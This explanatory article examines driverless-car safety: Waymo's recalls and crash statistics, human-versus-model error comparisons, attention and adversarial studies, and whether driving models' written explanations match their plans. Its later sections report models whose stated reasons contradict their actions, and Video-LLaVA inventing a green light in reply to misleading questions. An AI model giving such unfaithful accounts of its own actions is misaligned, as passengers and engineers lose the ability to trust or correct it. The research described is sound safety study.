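The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from California freeways in mid-November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the DMV cited three cases of robotaxis entering construction zones in Burlingame and the attempt to pass the police car, and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway driving across the United States on 18 November and was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

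### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. BGR reported in December 2025 that the company claimed 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians. By September 2026, it was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

Waymo chose the comparison and has an interest in the result. A fair comparison has to match the cities and types of road and allow for minor human crashes that nobody reports. But the claimed differences would still be large even if the benchmark were substantially wrong. If human drivers on the same roads were twice as safe as Waymo's benchmark, a 95 per cent reduction would become 90 per cent, and an 80 per cent reduction would become 60 per cent.

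Outside checks are not fully independent. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a 2024 comparison of insurance claims, which also found far fewer claims per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. Claims are useful because they don't depend on how police record crashes. But Waymo employees helped write the study, and it was done before the company began offering freeway rides to the public.

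Crash rates also leave out most of the events behind the recalls, such as a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone. They also leave out the robotaxis that froze and blocked traffic during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. About two dozen passes in Austin without a collision are weak evidence that such passes are safe. Even if each pass had a 12 per cent chance of causing a collision, there would be almost a 5 per cent chance of no collisions in 24 passes.

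Waymo says its cars are also safer than people around school buses, and CBS News quotes its safety chief as saying that human drivers commit more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's buses. Comparing that number with Waymo's requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. Waymo's cars had about two dozen violations between August and mid-January, which would come to roughly 50 over a school year. At that pace, they would match human drivers if they accounted for about one in 200 of the encounters, and do worse if their share was smaller. The company also says that human violations have fallen, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo, although its own recent record may be better too.

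### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran into the road near her primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said, as Blad reports, that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model of the same situation, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

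This is a serious point in the system's favour, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. The claimed difference is also believable. If both cars braked at 0.7 g, the Waymo slowed down over about 3.7 metres and the modelled driver over about 1.4. To gain the extra 2.3 metres at 17 mph, the Waymo would have started braking about 0.3 seconds earlier.

The comparison takes the approach speed as given. For the same braking distance and force, the speed at which a car would just have stopped is

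√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

so approaching about 1 mph slower might have prevented the contact. An attentive person might have slowed down in advance because children were arriving at school. Regulators first described the girl as coming from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings in Land Line, she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a junction and crossed in front of it. A driver who saw that queue outside a school might have expected a door to open.

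Another driver might not have slowed at all, and many would have been less attentive than the one in Waymo's model. The braking comparison doesn't cover how the car is meant to behave in school zones, including its speed, but NHTSA is examining this in its investigation.

### Why a safer car can make stranger mistakes

A driving system can prevent most of the crashes caused by ordinary human failures, such as distraction, and still do worse than people in unusual scenes. The numbers below are invented and show injury crashes over the same distance on the same roads.

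| Cause | Human drivers | Driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 90 | 5 |
| Misjudging an unusual scene | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

This system has 80 per cent fewer injury crashes overall and 50 per cent more in unusual scenes. The public would hear about the 15 strange crashes but not the 85 ordinary ones that the system prevented. The strange crashes don't make the system less safe than people overall, but its lower total doesn't mean that it can handle a police officer at a junction.

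The average also depends on where the car drives. If a new service area had three times as many unusual scenes, people would have 120 crashes and the system 50. The system's advantage would fall from 80 to 58 per cent even if the software stayed the same.

Waymo's cars share software, so their errors are also less independent than those of human drivers. The software release of August 2025 gave cars in several cities the same wrong response to a school bus, and seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. When a repair works, shared software also lets Waymo correct thousands of cars in less than two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain that many people.

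The California order came close to calibrated trust because it took Waymo's cars off freeways, where they had repeatedly entered construction zones, but let them keep driving on city streets.

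## People and models judging the same scenes

Researchers can give the same recorded scenes to people and models and compare their judgements. This is close to replaying a Waymo's journey with a human driver in its place, which nobody can do.

Jamonnak, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Geo-Context Aware Study of Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Spatial Video Data*, compared three neural networks with the drivers in about 130 hours of dashcam video from New York. Three times a second, each network predicted one of four actions: go straight, slow or stop, turn left, or turn right. The networks never controlled a car. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the driver did at that moment.

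In one clip, from a clear night on a main city street, a car ahead was braking while the driver kept going at 5.51 mph. All three networks predicted "slow or stop", with scores of 1.44 or 1.45, against 1.14 to 1.27 for going straight. These scores can't be probabilities, as the paper calls them, because they exceed 1. If they are the raw outputs that a network normally converts into probabilities, the networks gave slowing or stopping only about 1.2 to 1.4 times the probability of going straight.

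Jamonnak and colleagues suggest that the driver felt able to continue because the car was moving so slowly. They did not interview the driver, but the explanation is plausible. At 5.51 mph, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 0.7 g stops in about 3 metres. If the driver had more room than that, continuing and slowing were both reasonable, but all three networks were still scored as wrong.

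In another scene, a queue at a junction was just starting to move. The driver went ahead, but the networks again predicted slowing or stopping, probably because the driver expected the gap in front to open while the networks relied on what was already visible.

All three networks had learned from the same collection of video and could easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they are right.

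### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a model each judge whether to stop in 1,000 road scenes, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. They have the same accuracy but may fail on different scenes. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 81 per cent of scenes and both wrong in 1 per cent, so they agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82 per cent of them. Agreement at that level is no evidence that they find the same scenes difficult. *Error consistency* measures how far the agreement goes beyond chance:

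κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The person and the model each make 100 errors, and κ depends on how many of these fall on the same scenes.

| Errors in common | Scenes where they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 820 | 0 |
| 50 | 900 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 |

A low κ helps when a person supervises the car. At a κ of zero, the person would judge 90 of the system's 100 errors correctly and could step in if they were watching the road. But a low κ also makes the system hard to predict. A driver who expects it to make errors only in scenes that they find hard would anticipate just 10 of the 100.

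Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this measure to people and image classifiers in *Beyond Accuracy*. Networks with quite different designs made very similar errors, but their consistency with people was little better than chance. In *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues tested newer networks on distorted pictures, and the best matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets. They still made different errors from people, although training on far more images often reduced the difference.

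Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, checked whether such results could be due to chance. The difference between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between networks did not. Small tests are especially unreliable when accuracy is high. With 100 scenes and 90 per cent accuracy on both sides, one shared error is expected by chance, and a second would raise κ from 0 to 0.11.

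### Shape and texture

People and networks may make different errors because they rely on different features of a picture. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22 per cent of the time.

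The researchers then trained the same network design on photographs repainted in the styles of different paintings, which made texture a poor clue to the label. Its share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

Later models have moved closer to people. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a vision network with 22 billion parameters gave shape answers 87 per cent of the time. Progress has been less even for *vision-language models*, which take images and text and answer in text. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues found in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025) that rewording the prompt could move the share of shape answers from as low as 49 per cent to as high as 72 per cent. None of the models they tested reached the human figure.

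The original result may also have exaggerated the role of texture. A picture of a cat with elephant skin sets shape against texture, so it measures which cue has more influence on a network's answer, but not how much the network depends on either. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one kind of cue at a time. They found that the older networks depended mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline) and that newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence.

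In the tests by Ma and colleagues, people relied on the word "STOP" more than the detectors did. The word is a smaller detail than the sign's outline, so road signs don't fit a simple contrast in which people rely on shape and machines rely on texture.

### Where people and models look

Researchers can use an eye tracker to record where people look. A model processes the whole image at once and has no gaze to record, so researchers instead calculate a *saliency map*, a picture that marks the parts of the image estimated to have influenced the model's output.

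A common method multiplies each pixel's value by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. In the simple linear system described earlier, this is the pixel's value times its weight, and these products add up to the score minus the constant. In a deep network, the response to one pixel depends on all the others, so the resulting map of pixel contributions is only an approximation. Gaze is also an imperfect measure, since drivers can look straight at a motorcycle without noticing it.

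Ryu and Wallraven (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used both measures to compare people and models as an accident approached. They cut five overlapping two-second clips from each of 100 dashcam videos, half of which ended in a collision. The last clip stopped half a second before the impact or, in videos without a collision, half a second before the end. Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order and judged after each whether an accident was about to happen. Five vision-language models did the same task, with six wordings of the instructions.

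The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of accidents caught with the share of accident predictions that were right. Ryu and Wallraven calculated it separately for accidents and non-accidents, then averaged the two. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, and answering "no accident" every time would score 0.33.

| Part of the video, in seconds before the event | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | InternVL3 | VideoLLaMA3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
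|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 to 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 5.5 to 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 4.5 to 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 3.5 to 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 2.5 to 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The two commercial models, Gemini and o4-mini, did slightly better than people in the earliest clips, when there may have been little to see. People then improved sharply, mainly because they recognised more of the accidents, while the models improved much less. Even the best model scores were not far above chance.

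Agreement among people also rose, from a κ of 0.13 in the earliest clips to 0.77 in the last, calculated here across the whole group. Each model's κ stayed below 0.3, but this measured agreement between its own answers to different wordings of the same instructions, so it is not directly comparable with the human figure. A low κ for a model means that rewording the instructions often changed its judgement of the same clip.

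The test is an imperfect guide to driving. Each participant saw five overlapping clips from every video, so they may have recognised some scenes despite the random order. They also sat in a quiet room with nothing else to do, so they were probably more attentive than many drivers are. The models were general-purpose ones from 2025, not a car's driving system, and newer models might do better.

### Whether closer attention means better decisions

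To compare gaze with saliency maps, Ryu and Wallraven divided each frame into seven kinds of region, such as vehicles, people, road surface and sky, and ranked them by how much attention each received relative to its size. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Seven regions make 21 pairs. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by 21.

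InternVL3, the open model analysed most closely, matched people's rankings less well than people matched one another, and the gap stayed about the same as the accident approached. In four example clips, the model matched people well when their priorities were steady and poorly when those priorities shifted to something new, such as an overpass or an overhead sign.

If human-like attention made models better at this task, they should match people more closely on the clips they judge correctly. The researchers tested this under six conditions and found a clear difference in only one, ordinary driving without an accident when the prompt specified what to watch. In that condition, the average τ was 0.48 when the model did well and 0.36 when it did badly.

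That difference is little more than one extra pair of regions in the right order out of 21. The reported probability of it arising by chance was below 1 per cent, but six tests at that level would produce at least one false positive about 6 per cent of the time. The 250 clips also came in sets of five from the same videos, so they provided less independent evidence than 250 clips from different videos would have. None of the accident conditions showed a relationship.

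The researchers also tried to direct the models' attention. Prompts such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle" improved performance by about 7 per cent for both open and commercial models. Brightening the parts of the picture where people had looked improved it by about 4 per cent for the open models and under 1 per cent for the commercial ones. Neither method brought InternVL3's attention noticeably closer to people's, but prompts still raised its F1 score in the last clips from 0.56 to 0.61, so better judgement did not depend on a closer match.

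*Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios*, from psychologist Janet Hsiao's group, studied the simpler task of finding vehicles and pedestrians. It compared people's gaze with the features used by YOLOv5s, a small object detector. The detector did better when the features it used were more like those people attended to. It found vehicles, even partly hidden ones, as well as human experts did. It was much worse than people at finding pedestrians, and there the features it used also differed more from those people attended to.

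The two results are compatible. A detector has to use the part of the image containing a pedestrian to detect them, so a map that misses that part often goes with a missed detection. A model that predicts accidents must also work out where everything is going. The group's result is also a correlation, and pedestrians may be hard for a small detector, which could lower both its accuracy and its similarity to people.

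A related study, *Demystify deep learning AI for object detection* (2024), found that a detector's early layers, which pick out features such as edges, were more like people looking at a picture with no task, while its middle layers, which combine those features, were more like people searching for an object. Any single score for how closely a detector's attention resembles a person's therefore depends on which layers the researchers examine.

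Vision-language models can also match human gaze fairly well on still pictures. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models with no training on gaze could predict where people would look for an object, even when it was not there. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention* (2026) reports a broad match in scenes relevant to safety. A model that can predict where people look for a bus stop may still fail to detect that a van is drifting out of its lane, and the first paper says that driving would need tests with moving images.

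Other researchers have improved some driving models by adding data on human attention. In *FocusDrive* (2026), annotators chose the parts of a scene that mattered for driving, and a model that learned to locate them before reasoning did better than one that reasoned in text alone. Researchers at Tsinghua University improved several driving models by adding gaze data from the stage when drivers examine an object closely, according to the Chinese news report *最新研究:清华AIR团队揭示人类与智驾算法视觉注意力的本质差异* (青山, 2026). The team concluded that people and algorithms differ less in where they look than in how well they understand what matters there.

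These gains may come from information about which objects matter, whether it is supplied by gaze or in some other way. That would also explain why a short written prompt helped more than a gaze map in the accident experiment.

A model can also use the right part of the picture and still make the wrong decision. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*. On a rainy street, their model correctly identified an obstacle on the left and the saliency map highlighted it, but the model still predicted a left turn. A passenger who saw only the map would probably have expected the car to stay out of the left lane.

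For the same reason, comparing a saliency map with human gaze is a better test of whether the map is plausible than of whether it is faithful to the model. Testing faithfulness still requires changing the scene and running the model again.

### Small perturbations also affect people

In *Adversarial Examples That Fool Both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested the common claim that people are immune to the tiny perturbations that fool networks. They perturbed photographs to fool a group of networks, then showed each one to people for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a pattern that cut short further processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

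People made more mistakes when a perturbation pushed the picture towards the wrong label. The same perturbation caused fewer mistakes when the researchers turned it upside down before adding it, so noise alone does not explain the effect. In trials where the photograph showed neither of the two options, participants tended to choose the one the perturbation targeted.

Very short exposure makes this test hard, and a driver can usually look for longer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave people an easier comparison in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*. They altered two copies of the same photograph so that, for example, a network would label a vase "cat" in one copy and "truck" in the other. Then they showed people both copies and asked which was more like a cat.

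Neither copy looked like a cat, and participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. But they reliably picked the "cat" copy more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of the 255 brightness steps. That limit is slightly smaller than the change that made the car drive on in the worked example of a flip.

The perturbations affected people much less than they affected the networks. Suppose people pick the "cat" copy in 55 of 100 pairs. If they guess whenever the perturbation has no influence, it decided their answer in about 10 pairs, and they picked the "cat" copy by chance in 45 of the other 90. A network, by contrast, can label the vase a cat with high confidence in almost every picture made to fool it.

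The experiments also measured a much smaller effect than a changed decision. Someone who finds one vase very slightly more cat-like than another would still call both of them vases. None of these studies showed a perturbation causing a driver to go through a stop sign. The results show that people are not completely immune to perturbations, but they don't suggest that stickers designed to fool a detector would have a similar effect on a driver's decision to stop.

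The results from Veerabadran and colleagues complicate Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that networks rely on useful patterns that people can't see or would never use. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are both sensitive to some of the same statistical patterns in natural images. People may detect those patterns slightly without being aware of it, then give them very little weight compared with the obvious shape of an object such as a vase.

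### When the human answer is wrong

Most of these comparisons treat the human answer as correct, but Hosseini Azad and colleagues found cases where they think it was wrong. Their model takes a single dashcam frame, predicts which of four actions is appropriate, and gives reasons from a list of 21. It was trained on and scored against answers from human annotators.

A human annotator labelled one frame "turn right", although snow, a pavement and a person left no lane on that side. The model did not predict a right turn and gave "no lane on the right" as a reason. In a second frame, the researchers judged that the annotator had got both the action and the reason wrong and the model had got both right. The standard scoring counted the model's answers as errors in both frames.

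The two pictures show that a model can be right when the human label is wrong, but not how often this happens. Hosseini Azad and colleagues say that their scores would have been "significantly higher" if they had allowed for such cases, but they do not give a count. They also judged their own model's disagreements with the labels themselves. A fairer check would ask people who had not seen the model's answers.

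Even a few wrong labels can account for a large share of the disagreements between a model and the labels. Suppose 1,000 frames are each labelled "stop" or "don't stop", and 50 of the labels are wrong. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the label is correct, it would disagree with 140 labels, 45 of which are wrong.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 45 |
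| Model wrong | 95 | 5 |

The model agrees with the label in 860 of the 1,000 frames, so it scores 86 per cent although its true accuracy is 90. The annotator is wrong in 45 of the 140 disagreements, nearly a third. If researchers recheck only the disagreements and correct the labels, the score rises to 90.5 per cent. This is slightly too high because they don't check the five frames where the model and the label agree but are both wrong.

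By the same calculation, a better model that was right in 99 per cent of frames would disagree with the label in about 59 frames, and the label would be wrong in about 50 of them. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent errors on a fixed set of labels may therefore be human errors.

Some disagreements, like the one over the braking car in New York, have no correct side. Annotators could mark both actions as acceptable in such a scene, but a network trained only to imitate that driver would learn to keep going.

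## Driving models that explain themselves in words

A saliency map marks part of a picture but doesn't show why that part mattered. Some newer driving models also write a sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Passengers can read that without training, and most would take it as the reason for the stop. Whether it is the real reason depends on how the model produces the sentence and the manoeuvre.

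### From picture to sentence to path

A vision-language model splits an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds these into a language model together with a question. The language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, using the picture, the question and the words already written. Its training rewards text that resembles the training examples. If someone asks why a car has stopped, the model produces the kind of sentence that usually goes with such a picture.

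A *vision-language-action model* also outputs a path for the car, usually as a series of points to reach over the next few seconds. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models, which link words to movement in different ways:

- **AutoVLA** writes its reasoning, then continues the same sequence with coded movements.
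- **Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5**, from the chip company Nvidia, write one sentence giving a decision and its cause. A second network then draws the path from the language model's internal state.
- **ORION** answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a numerical summary instead of the text.

The researchers left out another model, OmniDrive, because the part that plans its path does not use the reasoning at all.

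In the four tested models the text comes before the path, but that does not make it the cause. Call everything the model receives *x*, including the camera images and the car's recent motion. Call the text *c* and the path *a*. The model produces *c* with probability p(c | x), then *a* with probability p(a | c, x). The planner still has *x* when it chooses the path, so it can ignore the text completely, in which case

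p(a | c, x) = p(a | x)

whatever the text contains. A red light can then lead to the words "stop for the red light" and, separately, to braking. The two will agree whenever both are right, and nobody watching could tell that the words had no effect. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a set of tests for these models, asks whether reasoning informs a model's actions "or merely decorate[s] them".

### Changing the words but not the road

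To find out, Manalu and colleagues altered each model's text, put it back, and had the model plan again from the same images. Even a paraphrase can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted that shift from the results. They also blanked the cameras to measure how far the path moved without a view of the road. The table gives the average movement in metres.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked |
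|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Changing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. AutoVLA's path moved further when dots replaced the text than when the text gave a different decision. This may be because AutoVLA's training always put sentences in that position, so a row of dots is a more unusual input than a wrong sentence.

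The words had more influence in Alpamayo-1.5. Changing its decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", moved the path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so a fifth of its effect is still substantial. The end of the path moved by 2.1 metres on average, which could easily put a stopping car over the line.

A weak response to altered text is sometimes correct. If the text reads "the path ahead is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the planner should keep braking despite its explanation. Following the text would make the explanation faithful, but the car would hit the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues measured how far the paths moved, not whether the driving became better or worse.

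### Erasing the stated reason from the picture

The researchers also edited the images. When a model's text named a single removable object, they erased that object, its shadow and its reflections from every camera view and ran the model again. They prepared edited images for 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new text no longer cited the missing object, so the text did depend on the images.

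The path did not always change when the model's stated decision did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first output a decision to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the decision became "Nudge left due to the vehicle entering from the right", but the path stayed about the same. The researchers do not say how many such cases they found.

They then compared each model's words with its path in unaltered scenes where the text gave a direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection of driving data. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance.

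The high agreement between AutoVLA's text and its path is weak evidence of faithfulness, because changing the text had little effect on the path. The model also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the words and the turn. Alpamayo's poor result may be partly due to the test, which measured only where the path ended. A car that nudged right around a truck, as its text described, and then followed a bend to the left would be scored as contradicting that text. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests they were proper turns, which are much easier to score.

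Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained models with and without images to test how much the images mattered. Planning could stay strong without images or written reasoning, but it got worse without the textual information that came with each scene. This is compatible with the large effect of blanking the cameras, because a model that never receives images can learn to plan from other inputs, while one that has learned to use images will plan worse when they are removed. A good planning score therefore doesn't prove that a model is using what the cameras show.

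Scoring a model's written reasoning alone does not show whether that reasoning produced its answer. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests ten driving models and three general ones on questions about cause and effect, and uses two language models to score their reasoning from 0 to 2 on several qualities. One driving model, UniDrive-VLA, averaged 1.31 for consistency between its reasoning and its answer but only 0.74 for awareness of the conditions on which a cause depends. The two scoring models agreed closely, but they were judging what the reasoning contained.

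### Two scenes that look alike

A person comparing two nearly identical street scenes can pick out the one detail that calls for a different action. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, tested whether vision-language models can do the same. Their benchmark has 6,650 questions about 1,295 pictures and includes pairs of very similar scenes. For each picture, a model had to choose the best of six actions, such as driving straight, slowing down or staying still. In one pair, the right action is to slow down in one picture and turn left in the other.

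The test compares how often a model gets both pictures right with what its accuracy on single pictures predicts. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the prediction is

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

or 64 of every 100 pairs. It would get one picture right in 32 pairs and neither in 4. If it gets both right in fewer than 64, its errors fall in separate pairs more often than chance would explain. This happens when a model gives both pictures the same answer although they need different ones.

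At 80 per cent accuracy, the result can't fall far below the prediction. The model makes 40 errors in 200 pictures, and these can affect at most 40 of the 100 pairs, so it must get both pictures right in at least 60. The models that Tang and colleagues tested were much less accurate, so their results could fall much further below the prediction. The table gives percentages, and the numbers after the model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

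| Model | Single pictures right | Both right, predicted | Both right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llava 7B | 44.6 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Phi 6B | 43.8 | 19.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama 11B | 32.1 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 39.3 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 37.5 | 14.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 42.9 | 18.4 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 44.6 | 19.9 | 10.7 |
| Llava 72B | 48.2 | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 90B | 32.1 | 10.3 | 12.5 |

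Eight of the nine models fell below the prediction. Tang and colleagues mark five of the drops as statistically significant, two of them only at the 10 per cent level. They report 60 pairs, but the percentages fit 56, so one pair changes a result by 1.8 percentage points. The small differences for the two models at the bottom of the table therefore mean very little.

Llava 7B's result is hard to explain by chance. On 56 pairs, its accuracy would mean 50 right answers out of 112. If those were spread at random, about 11 pairs would have both answers right. None did, so the 50 right answers must have come from 50 different pairs.

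A driving model can also keep the same decision despite a difference that a person would act on, which is the reverse of a decision flip. Both can happen if the model relies on patterns other than the detail that matters to a driver. For example, a child stepping off the kerb may change only a small part of the picture, so a model that relies on the rest may not stop.

The models also had to write out their reasoning before answering. In the two Qwen models that the researchers examined most closely, faulty logic was the most common error, and some right answers came with wrong reasoning. Scores for naming the most important object in a scene were only weakly related to scores for choosing the right action. The relationship would probably be stronger if the named object usually led to the decision, but a model can choose "slow down" correctly while naming a parked van instead of the pedestrian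 beside it.

These were general-purpose models. They answered questions about single pictures from a front-facing camera and did not plan a path. Newer models may do better.

### When the words and the plan disagree

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) measures disagreement between the decision a driving model states and the path it plans. The paper's own model states one of four speed decisions: stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate. A fixed rule then derives a decision from the speeds planned for the next three seconds. A final speed below 0.5 metres per second counts as stopping. Otherwise, a change of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing down or accelerating, and anything smaller counts as keeping speed.

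The *say-do gap* is the share of frames in which the stated decision differs from the one inferred from the planned speed. Suppose a car travelling at 8 metres per second outputs "slow down" and its planned final speed is 7.2. Under the rule, this plan counts as keeping speed, so the frame is a mismatch. If the planned final speed were 6.9, the plan would count as slowing down and match the words.

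An earlier model called MindDrive had a say-do gap of 83.5 per cent in simulated driving. In one scene, a pedestrian was crossing the road. For five successive frames, the model's text specified a slow or moderate steady speed while its planned speed rose. The simulated car hit the pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the fifth frame.

The 83.5 per cent figure overstates the problem for stopping, because it counts confusing "keep speed" with "accelerate" as a full mismatch. The figure was 19.8 per cent when the test was only whether the car was going to yield, by stopping or slowing down. The researchers also had to translate MindDrive's speed categories into their own, and they were comparing MindDrive with a model they had built.

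Part of MindDrive's problem came from its training examples. Each one paired a written decision with the driving of an *expert*, whose recorded motion the model learns to copy. The written speed decision matched what the expert did over the next three seconds in only 40 per cent of frames, so the model was often learning to write a decision that didn't match the driving it was learning to copy.

Zhang and colleagues corrected this by taking each written decision from the expert's actual motion. But accurate labels don't ensure that a planner uses the words. If the expert stops at a red light and the label is "stop", the planner can fit the example perfectly by responding to either the light or the word. Training doesn't penalise it for responding only to the light, so it may later stop in a similar scene even when the model writes "slow down".

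To break this link, they created alternative versions of each scene that kept the expert's route but changed the speeds to match other decisions. They removed versions in which the car would hit another road user or break the rules for red lights and stop signs. The same camera images of a red light might then appear in two examples, one where the car stops and another where it slows down. Only the word distinguishes the two, so the planner has to use it.

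When the researchers trained the model on the expert's decision alone, the say-do gap, which measures disagreement between the model's words and its plan, rose from 2.0 to 25.0 per cent. Its average error in predicting the expert's position three seconds ahead barely changed, from 1.19 to 1.20 metres. A standard test of planning accuracy would therefore not have revealed the wider gap. The model's driving score in the simulator, however, fell from 76.5 to 73.6.

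In a test that forced the written decision to a different value, Commit2Drive's plan followed the new decision in at least 99 per cent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for MindDrive. This shows that Commit2Drive's stated decision controls its planned speed. It is better evidence than close agreement between words and plans, which can occur without either affecting the other. The test does not show why the model chose that decision, because the planner would respond to "stop" in the same way whether the word came from a red light or from a shadow.

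Even this model's stated decision differed from the car's subsequent motion in 52.4 per cent of frames, because the model makes a new plan at every step and can replace "slow down" a moment later. Another model, SimLingo, had a much larger say-do gap of 49.3 per cent, but its words differed from the subsequent motion in only 21.0 per cent of frames. Passengers see the motion but not the plan, so SimLingo would seem more reliable to them.

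### Right and wrong actions, right and wrong explanations

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort explanations into four groups by whether the car's action was right and whether the explanation was right. Their example for the two groups with a wrong action is a car that drives through a red light. The table extends the example to a car that stops.

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
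| **Right action:** the car stops at the red light | "The light is red." | "A pedestrian is crossing," when nobody is there |
| **Wrong action:** the car drives through | "The car should have stopped, as the light was red." | "The light turned green." |

They consider a wrong action with a wrong explanation the worst of the four combinations, because the passenger gets no sign that anything has gone wrong. A correct explanation of a wrong action can at least alert the passenger and help engineers find the fault.

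But "right" here means that the explanation fits what happened on the road, while a faithful explanation has to fit what happened inside the system. If a car stops at a red light because the vehicle in front has stopped, "the light is red" is true but isn't the reason the car stopped.

An explanation can also be false about the road but faithful to the decision, as "the light is green" would be if the system misread the red light as green. In a similar case, researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues, who describe this case, suggest that a display reading "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" might have prompted someone in the car to intervene.

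In the table, that display would count as a wrong explanation of a wrong action, as would an invented green light. But the passenger needs the display because it exposes the mistake. The four combinations would be more useful if the table recorded separately whether the explanation gives the real cause.

### Questions with a false premise

The invented green light came from an experiment with Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested it on six driving scenes lasting 4 to 12 seconds. It correctly explained three of them when asked ordinary questions about what the car was doing.

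The model gave false answers in the other three. In one, the car was turning right, and the researchers asked, "Why is the car making a left turn?" The model's answer was that it was turning left to avoid a collision with oncoming traffic. In another, a misleading question led it to report a red light where there was no traffic light. In the third, the car drove through a red light, and the model's explanation was that the light had turned green, which would have justified the manoeuvre but had not happened.

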